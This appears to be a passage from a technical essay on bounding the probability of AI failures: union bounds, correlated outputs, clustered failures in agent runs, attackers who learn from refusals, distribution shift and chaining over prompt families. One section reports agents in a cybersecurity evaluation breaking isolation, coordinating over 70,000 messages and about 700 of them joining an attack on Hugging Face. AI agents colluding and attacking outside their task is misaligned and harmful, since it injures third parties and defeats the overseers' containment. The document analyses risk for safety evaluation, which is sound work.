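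The lower bound is more useful to someone who wants to show that a failure is likely. If every pair of outputs is independent, then E[N²] = np + n(n−1)p². For a million outputs with p of one in a million, the lower bound on the probability of at least one failure is 50%, but pairwise independence also allows a probability close to 100%. When np is 0.01, pairwise independence puts the probability between 0.99% and 1%.

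### Draws that avoid one another

Independent attempts at a hard problem often repeat the same answer. *QuasiMoTTo* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reduces this repetition with a three-step sampler that spreads its draws over the possible answers. Each draw on its own still follows the model's distribution exactly.

1. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 into one piece for each possible first token, with lengths equal to the tokens' probabilities. Divide each piece in the same way for the second token, and so on. Every complete response then has its own piece, whose length is the probability of that response.
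2. Place k points along the interval at a spacing of 1/k, and shift them all by the same random amount, wrapping around at the end.
3. Return the k responses whose pieces contain the points.

The software follows each point down through the pieces that contain it, without building the whole division, so it can generate all k responses in parallel. The random shift makes each point, taken on its own, equally likely to land anywhere, so each response has the probability the model assigns it. One draw therefore still succeeds with probability p, and the chance of at least one success among the k draws is still at most min(1, kp).

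If all the correct responses lie in one stretch no longer than 1/k, two points can never both land in it, and the chance of a success is exactly kp. Other layouts can do worse than independent sampling. For instance, suppose the correct responses fill two stretches of length p/2 whose starting points are a multiple of 1/k apart. Whenever a point lands in one stretch, another point lands in the other, so for small p the chance of any success falls to kp/2.

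The layouts in the experiments were mostly favourable. Li and colleagues tested arithmetic puzzles, mazes, sudoku and transformations of one-dimensional grids. Their sampler matched the success rates of independent sampling with 25% to 47% fewer samples and came close to the ceiling. They also used it in GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that learns nothing from a group of attempts if they all succeed or all fail. Training then reached the same accuracy in half as many steps. The models had only 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters, and the puzzle answers were at most 280 tokens long, so it is unclear how much the method would save on long chains of reasoning, where many differently worded responses amount to the same solution.

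Savings of this size are about the most that the range from p to np allows. To succeed on one problem with probability 63%, independent sampling needs about 1/p draws, while draws that never succeed together need 0.63/p, or 37% fewer. At a total risk of 1%, the difference is close to zero, so a safety claim at that level would barely change if an operator adopted such a sampler.

After a random shuffle, the k draws are exchangeable, but the chance that at least one fails can still be higher than for independent draws. This doesn't contradict the result for shared prompts. By de Finetti's theorem, an exchangeable sequence that can continue indefinitely behaves like independent draws with a hidden common failure rate. A batch of k evenly spaced points can't continue, because one more point would require a different spacing. Exchangeability within a finite batch is therefore not enough to make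 1−(1−p)^n an upper limit.

Evenly spaced points also require a different estimator of success within k attempts. The standard estimator takes a larger set of attempts and computes the share of its k-member subsets that contain a success, which is valid only for independent draws. Li and colleagues instead take every second or every fourth point, because those points form a smaller evenly spaced set of the same kind.

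### Comparing two systems

Suppose system A gives 1,000 independent scores, each with a standard normal distribution. System B draws one normal score with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.1 and repeats it 1,000 times. At every positive threshold, a single output of B is more likely to exceed the threshold than a single output of A. At a threshold of 3.2, the probabilities are 0.18% for B and 0.07% for A. But B's outputs all have the same score, so the worst of them also exceeds 3.2 with probability 0.18%, while the worst of A's exceeds it with probability 50%.

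A developer could run into this by replacing a model that serves stored answers with one that samples afresh and fails less than half as often per output. The chance of at least one failure in a thousand outputs would still rise from 0.2% to 50%. A lighter tail lowers the union bound, but a system with a smaller upper bound on its risk can have a higher actual risk than another system.

The comparison is valid if the outputs are independent in both systems. Suppose that a score from A is no more likely than a score from B to exceed any given threshold. We can draw n random numbers between 0 and 1 and convert each into a score for A and a score for B by taking the corresponding quantile. For example, 0.9 becomes the score that 90% of a system's outputs do not exceed. Each A score is then at most the B score made from the same number, so A's maximum is at most B's. This construction, called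 a coupling, leaves the probabilities within each system unchanged, so A's maximum in the real systems is no more likely than B's to exceed any given threshold. The random numbers needn't be independent, as long as the outputs have the same dependence in both systems.

If B's outputs are independent and A's may depend on each other in any way, the chance that A's maximum exceeds t is still at most 1.58 times the chance that B's does.

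### Gaussian scores

Scores are jointly Gaussian if every weighted sum of them has a normal distribution. Their means, variances and correlations then determine all their joint probabilities, which allows a comparison based on correlations alone. Slepian's lemma, in the form stated by *Extremes of the 2d scale-inhomogeneous discrete Gaussian free field* (2019), concerns two lists X and Y of n jointly Gaussian scores with mean zero. If Xᵢ and Yᵢ have the same variance for every i, and Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) ≥ Cov(Yᵢ, Yⱼ) for every pair, then

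P(max X > t) ≤ P(max Y > t) for every t.

For intuition, *Average-case complexity in statistical inference* (2025) compares a list of independent Gaussian scores with a list that repeats one score. The second list has only one chance of containing a high score.

The lemma holds because raising the correlation between two scores raises the probability that all the scores stay below t. The rate of increase is the joint density of those two scores at (t, t), multiplied by the probability that the rest stay below t given that these two equal t. Neither factor can be negative, so moving gradually from the correlations of Y to those of X never lowers the probability that all the scores stay below t.

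Dependence between samples can have a large effect on the maximum. For 1,000 standard normal scores in which every pair has the same correlation, the chance that the maximum exceeds 3.2 is 50% at correlation 0, 37% at 0.1, 11% at 0.5 and 0.07% at 1.

Slepian's lemma requires equal variances, so it cannot compare A and B above. *Some Comparisons for Gaussian Processes* notes that this requirement often makes the lemma inapplicable. The Sudakov–Fernique inequality, which *Extrema of the two-dimensional Discrete Gaussian Free Field* (2017) presents alongside Slepian's lemma, drops the requirement but compares only expected maxima. The list with the larger mean squared difference E[(Xᵢ−Xⱼ)²] for every pair has the larger expected maximum. This difference is 0 for the copies in B and 2 for the independent scores in A, and their expected maxima are 0 and 3.24. The list with the larger expected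 maximum can still be less likely to exceed some thresholds. B's maximum is more likely than A's to exceed any threshold above about 9, though both probabilities are then below 10^-15.

Negative correlations would raise the maximum, but a large number of Gaussian scores cannot all be strongly negatively correlated. The variance of the sum of n scores cannot be negative, so the average correlation between pairs cannot be below −1/(n−1). Mulgund (2026), in *Stochastic Domination of Gaussian Maxima by the Regular Simplex*, proves that among Gaussian scores with mean 0 and variance 1, the maximum is most likely to exceed any given threshold when every pair has exactly this correlation. Slepian's lemma gives this result only if no pair has a correlation below −1/(n−1). If some pair does, others must be above it, and the lemma does not apply. Mulgund's proof covers these cases and is accompanied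 by a formalisation in the proof assistant Lean. For 1,000 scores and a threshold of 3.2, the least favourable correlations raise the probability only from 49.7% to just under 50%. The union bound is 69% because it also allows for dependence that Gaussian scores cannot have.

For absolute values, no condition on the correlations is necessary. Šidák and Khatri independently proved that if X₁, …, Xₙ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, then

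P(|Xᵢ| ≤ cᵢ for every i) ≥ P(|X₁| ≤ c₁) × … × P(|Xₙ| ≤ cₙ).

If each |Xᵢ| exceeds its limit with probability p, the chance that any of them does is thus at most 1−(1−p)^n. Šidák originally used the inequality to set limits that hold for several Gaussian quantities at once (Assouline, Chor and Sadovsky, 2024, *A refinement of the Šidák-Khatri inequality and a strong Gaussian correlation conjecture*). For 1,000 scores with standard deviation 1 and a total risk of 1%, the inequality gives a limit of 4.416 on each absolute value, compared with 4.417 from the union bound.

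Royen later proved a more general result, the Gaussian correlation inequality. As Assouline and colleagues state it, if the scores are split into two groups, the probability that all of them stay within their limits is at least the product of the probabilities for each group. An evaluator with separate guarantees for two batches can therefore multiply the two probabilities of no failure to get a lower bound for both batches together, even if scores in one batch depend on scores in the other.

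These results are about distance from zero in either direction, such as the error of a numerical answer. Harmfulness has only one bad direction, and the product inequality can fail for a one-sided threshold. For example, suppose X and −X each exceed a positive t with probability p. They can never both exceed it, so at least one does with probability 2p, which is more than the 1−(1−p)² for independent samples.

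Without the Gaussian assumption, even positive correlation between every pair doesn't guarantee a lower risk than independence. For example, three outputs could all fail with probability 0.3, exactly one could fail with probability 0.6 (each equally likely), and none could fail with probability 0.1. Each output then fails with probability 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Any two outputs fail together with probability 0.3, compared with 0.25 under independence, so every pair is positively correlated. Yet the probability of at least one failure is 0.9, compared with 0.875 under independence. Whenever two outputs fail, the third does too, which can't be inferred from the correlations and couldn't happen under a Gaussian distribution with the same correlations.

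Slepian's lemma applies if each score is an increasing function of an underlying Gaussian variable, as long as the underlying variables satisfy its conditions and the function is the same in both systems. The lemma can therefore apply even when scores have heavy tails or an upper limit. But an evaluator can't verify the Gaussian assumption from a histogram of single scores, because it concerns how the scores vary together.

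### Steps of one long run

An agent that misreads an instruction may repeat the same error for several steps, so its failures come in bursts. The steps of a run are not exchangeable, because neighbouring steps depend on each other more than distant ones do. A common assumption is that they are stationary, meaning that a stretch of consecutive steps of a given length has the same joint distribution wherever it begins.

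For many stationary sequences, a single number corrects the independent formula. This number is the extremal index. Its literature calls it θ, but η is used below because θ already means the per-prompt failure probability. Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Some variations on the extremal index*, give Leadbetter's definition. Let the threshold rise with n so that the expected number of scores above it approaches a constant τ. If the probability that no score exceeds the threshold approaches e^(−ητ), then η is the extremal index. It lies between 0 and 1 and equals 1 for independent scores. When p is small and n is large,

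P(any failure) ≈ 1 − e^(−η·n·p).

The index η is usually the reciprocal of the average cluster size. To see why, we can divide the run into blocks of r steps, where r is large but much smaller than n. A block has rp failures on average, so if blocks with any failures have m on average, the chance that a block has any is rp/m. There are n/r blocks, so if they are nearly independent, the chance that none has a failure is about (1−rp/m)^(n/r), or roughly e^(−np/m), which gives η = 1/m.

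In an example from Buriticá and colleagues, the score at each step is the largest of three consecutive independent draws. One very high draw raises three scores in a row, so high scores typically occur in runs of three and the index is 1/3.

The correlation between neighbouring steps does not determine the index. Suppose each score is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh random noise, and a failure is a score whose absolute value exceeds a high threshold. With normal noise, the index is 1. With noise from a Student distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has power-law tails, the index is 1−0.9⁴, or about 0.34, and the average cluster has about three failures. The value of 1 describes the limit as the threshold rises, and at a moderate threshold even the scores with normal noise produce several failures in a row.

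An analyst can estimate the index from a log by dividing the number of clusters by the number of failures. *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) describes this as the early approach. The analyst first has to decide when a cluster ends, for instance after ten harmless steps in a row, and the estimate can depend heavily on this choice. If a log of 100,000 steps has 100 failures in 20 clusters, then p is 0.001 and η is 0.2. A run of 1,000 steps then has a failure with probability of about 18%, compared with 63% if the steps were independent. The product ηp is the rate of clusters, here 20 per 100,000 steps, so the analyst could also have used that rate directly.

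The average cluster size can be misleading if a few clusters are extremely long. *Dynamical counterexamples regarding the Extremal Index* (Abadi, Freitas and Freitas, 2018) discusses a sequence, constructed by Smith, that has an index of 1/2 even though the limiting distribution of cluster sizes contains only single failures. Half of the failures in such a sequence belong to clusters that become longer and rarer as the threshold rises. These clusters vanish from the limiting distribution but still count towards the average in any finite block. A log of ordinary length may contain none of them, which would make p look too low and η too high but barely affect the estimated rate of clusters.

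The approximation also requires that distant blocks be nearly independent and that a failure not make later failures likely forever. A task prompt that affects every step of a run can violate both conditions. If 1% of tasks have a failure rate of 0.1 per step and the rest have none, a run of 1,000 steps on a random task fails with probability at most 1%, and no single index gives the right probability for every run length. It is better to apply the index within each kind of task and then average the probabilities over tasks. Stationarity fails if an agent becomes less reliable as its context fills up, or if the risk of a step depends on what earlier steps revealed.

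## Attempts that learn from earlier ones

The union bound holds under any dependence between outputs, but it must be computed from each output's failure probability in the actual run. Testers usually measure p on outputs from separate, fresh sessions. In deployment, the fortieth output may follow 39 attempts by the same attacker, a long conversation, notes the model saved earlier, or messages from other agents. If any of these makes a failure more likely, that output's failure probability exceeds p, and np may be too low. Clustering of failures can only make np too high, so learning from earlier attempts is the more dangerous kind of dependence.

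### A bound that holds after every history

The history of an output is everything that happened before it and could affect it, including earlier prompts and outputs, stored memory and messages. Suppose that each of n outputs fails with probability at most p given any history that can occur. Then

P(any failure) ≤ 1−(1−p)^n,

exactly as for independent outputs. The proof follows the run one output at a time.

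1. Let aᵢ be the probability that the first i outputs are all harmless, with a₀ = 1.
2. Then aᵢ equals aᵢ₋₁ times the probability that output i is harmless, given that all the earlier ones were.
3. That second factor is an average over the histories without a failure. After each of them, output i is harmless with probability at least 1−p, so the average is also at least 1−p.
4. Multiplying the n factors gives aₙ ≥ (1−p)^n.

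The proof uses only histories without a failure, so the bound still holds for a model that becomes erratic after its first failure, even if it then fails many more times.

If the limit p also holds after earlier failures, we can also bound the number of failures. *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* (2018) shows that, for any k, n such outputs are no more likely to include k or more failures than n independent outputs that each fail with probability p. For a thousand outputs and p = 0.001, the chance of five or more failures is at most 0.4%. If we know only that each output fails with probability 0.001 on average over histories, the chance could be 20%, because exactly five outputs might fail in one run out of five and none in the others.

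It is easy to condition on the wrong information here. *On Distributed Colouring of Hyperbolic Random Graphs* (2025) describes this error in a published proof about an algorithm that colours a network by having each node try a random colour. The proof bounded the chance that a node stays uncoloured, whatever colour a neighbour had tried, but the theorem required a bound that held whether or not the neighbour stayed uncoloured. If the neighbour stayed uncoloured, the node must have tried the same colour, so it was certain to stay uncoloured too. A tester could make the same mistake by bounding the failure probability for every sequence of earlier prompts but not for every sequence of earlier results. Suppose a safety filter is switched off on one day in a thousand. Knowing the earlier prompts doesn't help the tester tell whether the filter is off, but after one failure it is much more likely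 that the filter is off and that more failures will follow.

### Chances that change with the history

Often no small p holds after every history. Let qᵢ be the failure probability of output i given its history. This is a random quantity because the history is random, and its average E[qᵢ] is the marginal failure probability of output i. The union bound therefore gives

P(any failure) ≤ E[q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ].

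The mistake in using np is to replace E[qᵢ] with a p that someone measured in isolation.

For example, suppose an attacker's first attempt succeeds with probability 10^-4, and the attacker learns enough from each refusal to double the chance of success on the next attempt.

| Attempts, n | Chance on the last attempt | Sum of the chances | Exact chance of any failure | n × 10^-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
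| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 0.16% | 0.31% | 0.31% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 5.1% | 10.2% | 9.9% | 0.10% |
| 12 | 20.5% | 41.0% | 35.7% | 0.12% |
| 14 | 81.9% | 163.8% | 93.1% | 0.14% |

After ten attempts the attacker has about a 10% chance of at least one success, a hundred times the 0.1% that the fixed p gives. The measurement of 10^-4 was correct, but it applied only to the first attempt. The tenth attempt contributes 5.1%, half of the sum. A tester who used 5.1% as the limit for each of the ten attempts would get a valid but loose bound of 41%. By the fourteenth attempt the sum is above 100%, so it no longer limits the risk.

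Attackers may also differ in what they learn. Suppose the first refusal gives a useful hint to one attacker in ten. With the hint, each of the next hundred attempts succeeds with probability 1%, and without it, with probability 0.01%. The average chance per attempt is 0.109%, so the expected sum of the chances over the hundred attempts is 10.9%. The exact chance of any success is 7.2%. A limit that holds after every history must cover the case with the hint, so it gives 63%. Using the isolated p gives 1%, which is too low.

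### A random number of attempts

Attackers rarely fix the number of attempts in advance. Let T be the number they end up making. If the failure probability is at most p after every history, and the decision to make each attempt depends only on what happened before it, then

P(any failure) ≤ p·E[T].

To prove this, consider attempt i. The attacker makes this attempt with probability P(T ≥ i) and decides to make it before seeing its output, so the chance that it both takes place and fails is at most p·P(T ≥ i). Summing over i gives a bound of p·E[T], because the probabilities P(T ≥ i) add up to E[T]. This is a form of Wald's equation, which relates the expected total of a random number of terms to the expected number of terms.

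For instance, if users make eight attempts per session on average and p is 10^-5, the chance of a failure in a session is at most 0.008%. This remains true if a few users make five hundred attempts, although a bound based on that maximum would be 0.5%.

The bound is exact for an attacker who has probability p of succeeding on each attempt and stops at the first success, because such an attacker never succeeds more than once. With p = 0.001 and a limit of 1,000 attempts, the attacker makes 632 attempts on average and succeeds with probability 63.2%.

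When the chances change, the sum of the qᵢ up to attempt T replaces pT, and its expectation is the bound. We can't multiply the chance on a first attempt by the average number of attempts, because people tend to persist when they are making progress. In the hint example, suppose that attackers without the hint give up after the first refusal. Attackers then make about 11 attempts on average, and multiplying by the first-attempt chance of 10^-4 gives 0.11%. But the expected sum is about 10%, because nearly all the later attempts come from attackers who have the hint.

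The bound also fails if someone chooses which attempts to count after seeing the outputs. Suppose a red team makes a thousand independent attempts with p = 0.001 and publishes only the worst output. That output is a failure with probability 63%, not 0.1%. An operator who removes failed sessions from the log as "misconfigured" makes the opposite error and finds too few failures. The bound still holds if someone decides to stop after a failure, but no rule that uses only the past can reliably stop just before one.

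### When deployment differs from the test

Even without any learning, the mix of prompts may differ between the test and deployment. Suppose no prompt-output pair is more than R times as likely in deployment as in the test. Then a failure is also at most R times as likely, because its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the failing pairs. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, state this bound in logarithms and call it trivial, but it may be enough for a checker.

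If the model and its settings are the same in testing and deployment, R depends only on the prompts, because the probability of an output given its prompt cancels from the ratio. For example, suppose chemistry questions make up 0.1% of the test and 2% of deployment, no other kind of question becomes more common, and the mix of questions within each kind stays the same. Then R is 20. A test bound of 10^-8 per output becomes 2 × 10^-7 in deployment, and the bound for a million outputs rises from 1% to 20%.

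The ratio should be applied to each output before the union bound, which gives a bound of nRp. Applying it to a whole log gives a much looser bound, because ratios multiply over independent outputs. With R = 2, a particular log of a hundred outputs could be 2^100 times as likely in deployment as in the test.

An attacker can make R very large. If a test chooses uniformly among 10,000 prompts and the attacker always sends the worst one, R is 10,000. If deployment contains a kind of prompt that the test never included, R is infinite and there is no bound. For an attacker who learns, the limit R must hold for the next prompt after every history, where the prompt includes all the text and memory the model receives. Each output then fails with probability at most Rp given any history, so the chance of at least one failure in n outputs is at most 1−(1−Rp)^n.

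A small average shift is much less reassuring than a small R. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the mean logarithm of the ratio over deployment outputs. Suppose deployment raises the chance of a failure from one in a million to 1%, without changing the relative probabilities of outputs within the failing group or within the harmless group. The KL divergence is only 0.082, because only 1% of deployment outputs have the ratio of 10,000 and the other 99% are slightly less likely than before. With the same divergence, an event that occurs in half of the test outputs could occur in at most about 70% of deployment outputs. A KL divergence small enough to keep common behaviour fairly stable can therefore allow a ten-thousandfold increase in a rare failure.

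The mean of the squared ratio, taken over test outputs, lies between the average and the maximum. In *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012), van Erven and Harremoës treat all three as Rényi divergences, a family that gives more weight to large ratios as the order rises. If the largest ratio is at most 4, the mean squared ratio is also at most 4, and the KL divergence is at most log 4, or 1.39. The table gives the upper bound on deployment risk that each fact alone implies.

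| What we know about the shift | Test risk 10^-6 | Test risk 10^-12 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio at most 4 | 4 × 10^-6 | 4 × 10^-12 |
| Mean squared ratio at most 4 | 0.2% | 2 × 10^-6 |
| KL divergence at most 1.39 | 12.8% | 5.8% |

The second row comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the deployment risk to the square root of the product of the test risk and the mean squared ratio. Dupuis and colleagues prove a more general version that uses other powers of the ratio. The bound in the third row holds because sorting outputs into failures and harmless outputs cannot increase the KL divergence. Under this bound, making the test risk a million times smaller lowers the limit on deployment risk by only about half. At a divergence of log(1/p), which is 13.8 for a one-in-a-million failure, the bound allows the failure to become certain.

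### Agents that were not isolated

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation that should have kept them apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

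The agents' decisions to join were strongly correlated. About 20% of the agents exchanging messages were participating when one agent confirmed an important advance, and that share then rose rapidly. Of 533 agents that had been in contact for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined, though some perhaps only briefly. If each had joined independently with probability 20%, we would expect about 107 participants, with a standard deviation of about 9, instead of more than 480. Some agents also directed others. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found nine that had received assignments traceable to a single coordinating agent.

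These figures do not measure how much the messages raised each agent's probability of joining. The investigators studied only agents that had used the message board, and many of those had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, which gave them a reason to look for help. They also had only six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable, to read the transcripts. But the agents' recorded reasoning is evidence that the messages had an effect, since they joined partly to help the others.

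Testing one agent in isolation would not have given a valid p for this run, because the test would have lacked the messages that were part of each agent's history. The agents also failed together, so counting the failing agents would greatly overstate the number of separate incidents.

A claim that relies on isolation should include the chance that isolation breaks. Let β be the probability that a run reaches a history outside the permitted set, and suppose each output fails with probability at most p after every permitted history. Then

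P(any failure) ≤ β + 1−(1−p)^n.

This follows because a failure must occur either before the run leaves the permitted histories or after. The first has probability at most 1−(1−p)^n by the earlier proof, and the second has probability at most β. For a thousand agents with p = 10^-6, the 1−(1−p)^n term is about 0.1%. If isolation breaks in 2% of runs, so that β = 2%, the total bound is about 2.1%, and reducing p further would barely lower it.

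### Testing with histories

A tester should first establish how many turns and retries a history can contain in deployment, and whether it can include stored memory, tool results or messages from other agents. The operator can restrict the history by clearing memory between sessions or limiting retries, but the tester still has to check that these restrictions work.

For ordinary users, the tester can sample whole conversations that resemble those in deployment and measure the failure rate at each turn. This estimates E[qᵢ], and the sum of these expectations bounds the probability of any failure in the conversation, so the tester doesn't need a limit on qᵢ that holds for every history. If the failure rate is 10^-5 on each of the first ten turns and 10^-4 on each of the next ten, the bound for a twenty-turn conversation is 0.11%. Testing only first turns and applying that rate to all twenty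 would have given 0.02%.

An attacker chooses the histories, so an average over ordinary conversations isn't enough. The tester needs either a limit that holds after every permitted history or evidence from attackers who can respond to refusals, use the same memory and make as many attempts as deployment allows. A fixed list of attack prompts cannot supply this evidence because real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model, as Jones and colleagues warn. Even a strong red team tests only some strategies, so its failure to find a bad history does not prove that none exists.

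The resulting claim should include its conditions. For example, a developer might state that each reply fails with probability at most 10^-6 after any history of up to twenty turns, with no memory from other sessions and no contact with other agents. If the developer has tested only an average over users' conversations, the claim should be about that average rather than "any history". Allowing a hundred turns or switching on memory creates histories outside the claim, so the developer would have to test again.

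## Infinite families of prompts or outputs

Some safety claims cover every member of a family instead of n draws. The family might be all prompts of 20 tokens, all rewordings of a request or all temperatures between 0.7 and 1. The union bound then has an enormous or infinite number of terms. A bound on the worst member is often still possible if neighbouring members have nearly equal scores, but rewordings of a prompt often don't.

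Let Xₜ be the score of member t, where t is now a label rather than a threshold. An infinite family may not have a maximum score, so we use the supremum, written sup Xₜ, which is the smallest number that no score exceeds.

### A bound on each member is not enough

Draw U uniformly from the interval [0, 1]. For every t in that interval, let Xₜ = 1 if t = U and Xₜ = 0 otherwise. Any t fixed in advance equals U with probability zero, so each Xₜ is 0 with probability one. Yet the supremum over t is always 1, because Xₜ = 1 when t = U.

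If t is a prompt and U is the seed of the random number generator, an attacker using someone else's server must choose t before the draw and never gets a failure. An attacker searching for prompts on a computer with a known seed can choose t after seeing U and always gets one.

The problem is also invisible in the differences between pairs of scores, because Xₛ and Xₜ are equal with probability one for any two fixed labels s and t. Theorems about suprema exclude such cases by requiring separability. Zhang and colleagues call a family separable if it has a countable set of members such that, with probability one, the score at every label t is a limit of scores from that set at labels approaching t. In the example, all the scores in any countable set are 0 with probability one, so the score of 1 at U is not such a limit. Continuous scores are separable, and so is any countable family, including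 the family of all prompts of finite length.

The same problem can occur in a finite family, even though finite families are separable. Suppose exactly one of a million prompts fails, chosen uniformly at random. Each prompt fails with probability one in a million, and any two prompts have the same result with probability 99.9998%, but the worst result is always a failure. A useful bound therefore has to account for both how much results differ between prompts and how many prompts there are.

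### The cost of counting every prompt

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^20, or about 10^94, prompts of 20 tokens. The natural logarithm of this number is about 216. If each score is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, the bound σ√(2 log n) on the expected maximum of n scores is about 21σ, compared with 5.3σ for a million outputs. For prompts of 200 tokens, the bound is about 66σ.

The level is much higher for heavier tails. If the tail is exp(−√t), the level grows like (log n)², which is about 47,000 for 20-token prompts. For a pass/fail score, a total risk of 1% would require a failure probability of 10^-96 on each prompt, which no test could establish.

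These figures would be about right if the scores for different prompts were independent and had the stated tails. A better bound requires information about how the scores are related. In *Probability in High Dimension*, van Handel (2016) describes the general principle that if the scores vary continuously enough across the family, the complexity of the family controls the supremum.

### Covering the family with one net

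The simplest way to use continuity is to replace the family with a finite set of representatives. Duchi (2021), in *Sub-Gaussian Processes and Chaining*, calls this the naive idea.

1. Choose a distance d(s, t) between members and a radius ε.
2. Choose a net, which is a finite set of members such that every member of the family is within ε of at least one of them. The smallest possible size of a net is the covering number, N(ε).
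3. Bound the maximum over the net with the union bound.
4. Add the most that a score can change within a distance of ε.

Suppose t runs from 0 to 1, each score is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1, and the score changes by at most 10 times the change in t. A net of ten points has radius 0.05 and gives a bound of √(2 log 10) + 0.5 = 2.65 on the expected supremum, even though the family is infinite. With fifty points the bound is 2.80 + 0.10 = 2.90, and with five it is 1.79 + 1 = 2.79. A finer net reduces the error within cells but increases the term from the union bound.

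In high dimensions, the size of the net depends heavily on the shape of the family. For example, someone with access to a model's internals can replace a token's vector with any weighted average of the vectors for all 50,000 tokens. Suppose these vectors have 4,096 coordinates and length at most 1. The standard net of radius 1/2 for all vectors of length at most 1 has up to 5^4096 members, for which the union bound gives 115σ. But Vershynin (2025), in *High-Dimensional Probability*, proves that m^k balls of radius 1/√k can cover all weighted averages of m such vectors, whatever the dimension. With k = 4, the radius is again 1/2 and the union bound gives 9.3σ. Both figures exclude the error within cells, which must still be added.

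### Chaining

Step 4 needs a limit on how much the score can change within a cell, which is itself a supremum over infinitely many members. Chaining bounds it with a finer net, then bounds the remaining error with a still finer one, and so on. It needs no fixed limit on the changes, only that they are sub-Gaussian relative to the distance:

E[exp(λ(Xₜ − Xₛ))] ≤ exp(λ²d(s, t)²/2) for every real λ and all s and t.

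Suppose each score has mean zero and the family is finite. Let D be a radius at which one member covers the whole family, and let εₖ = D/2^k.

1. For each k, choose a smallest net of radius εₖ. The net for k = 0 is a single member, t₀. For large enough k, the net is the whole family.
2. Start at any member t in the finest net, step to the nearest member of the next coarser net, and repeat until reaching t₀. The difference between the scores of t and t₀ is the sum of the changes along this chain.
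3. A step from net k to net k−1 has length at most 2εₖ. The starting point determines the step, so there are at most N(εₖ) different steps at this level. By the bound for finite maxima, the largest change among them averages at most 2εₖ√(2 log N(εₖ)).
4. Add the levels. Since the score of t₀ has mean zero, E[sup Xₜ] ≤ 2√2·Σ εₖ√(log N(εₖ)).
5. Covering numbers fall as the radius grows, so εₖ√(log N(εₖ)) is at most twice the integral of √(log N(ε)) from εₖ/2 to εₖ.

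The result is Dudley's entropy integral bound:

E[sup Xₜ] ≤ 4√2 ∫₀^∞ √(log N(ε)) dε.

The bound extends to infinite separable families through larger and larger finite subsets. Finer nets have more members, but the steps between successive nets are shorter, so the sum over all levels can stay finite.

### Brownian motion

Brownian motion is a continuous random path that starts at 0 and whose change between times s and t is normal with mean zero and variance |t − s|. The plain union bound on its maximum between times 0 and 1 is infinite because there are infinitely many times. The distance for chaining is √|t − s|, so each chosen time covers all times within ε² of it, and the number needed to cover the interval, N(ε), is 1/(2ε²) rounded up. The entropy integral is about 0.97, which gives a bound of 5.5 on the expected maximum.

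The true value is √(2/π), or about 0.80. After the path first reaches a level u, it is equally likely to end above or below u, so the probability that the maximum exceeds u is twice the probability that the endpoint does. The maximum therefore has the same mean as the absolute value of a standard normal variable.

Dudley's bound of 5.5 is almost seven times too high here. On a grid of fewer than about three million time points, even √(2 log n) is lower. The advantage of chaining is that its bound stays the same however fine the grid becomes.

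### Talagrand's theorem

van Handel (2025), in *On the subgaussian comparison theorem*, recounts how Dudley and Fernique showed that the entropy integral gives the right answer, up to a constant factor, for stationary Gaussian families. These look the same from every member. In other families the integral can be infinite when the supremum is not.

For example, let g₁, g₂, … be independent standard normal variables and let Xₖ = gₖ/√(1 + log k). By the union bound, the chance that any of these scores exceeds 3 is at most the sum of exp(−4.5(1 + log k)) over all k, which is about 1.2%. But log N(ε) grows like 1/ε² as ε shrinks, so the integrand grows like 1/ε and the integral diverges.

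Generic chaining avoids this loss. It uses sets T₀, T₁, …, where T₀ has one member and Tₖ has at most 2^(2^k). Write d(t, Tₖ) for the distance from t to the nearest member of Tₖ, and define

γ₂ = inf supₜ Σ 2^(k/2)·d(t, Tₖ),

where the infimum is over all choices of the sets. Dudley's method adds up the worst distance at each level, even if different members are worst at different levels. Generic chaining adds up the distances for each member first and then takes the worst total.

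Let Gₜ be a Gaussian family with mean zero, and let d(s, t) be the square root of E[(Gₜ − Gₛ)²]. Talagrand's majorizing-measure theorem states that, if the differences of Xₜ are sub-Gaussian relative to d, then

E[sup Xₜ]/c ≤ γ₂ ≤ c·E[sup Gₜ]

for a universal constant c. Because γ₂ is hard to calculate, van Handel regards the comparison between the two ends as one of the theorem's most useful features in practice. It bounds the expected supremum by a constant times the Gaussian one. For instance, any separable family on [0, 1] whose differences are sub-Gaussian relative to √|t − s| has an expected supremum of at most a constant times 0.80.

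In *Chaining*, Vershynin (2026) describes this comparison as a generalisation of the Sudakov–Fernique inequality, which needs no extra constant but applies only when both families are Gaussian. Comparing covariances is not enough outside the Gaussian case (*Subgaussian sequences in probability and Fourier analysis*, 2016), so Talagrand's condition concerns the whole tail of each difference.

A safety claim usually needs a probability and not just an average. *Sub-Gaussian Matrices on Sets* (2020) gives a version for families of points in ordinary space. If the differences have norm at most K times the distance, then for any u ≥ 1, with probability at least 1 − exp(−u²), no two scores differ by more than

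CK(E[sup Gₜ] + u × diameter),

where C is a universal constant and the diameter is the largest distance in the family. For a risk of 1%, u is 2.1, and for one in a million it is 3.7. The stricter risk therefore increases only the diameter term, and by less than a factor of two.

### Recent comparison results

Different prompts have different average scores, but the theorems above assume a mean of zero. Van Handel proved a comparison that allows for this. If mₜ is the average score of member t and Xₜ is now the deviation from it, then

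E[sup(Xₜ + mₜ)] ≤ E[sup(cGₜ + mₜ)].

The constant multiplies only the random part, so prompts with low averages contribute less to the bound. The proof builds on a method Jingbo Liu introduced in 2025. The result is equivalent to E[f(X)] ≤ E[f(cG)] for every convex function f, where X is a sub-Gaussian vector and G is a standard Gaussian vector.

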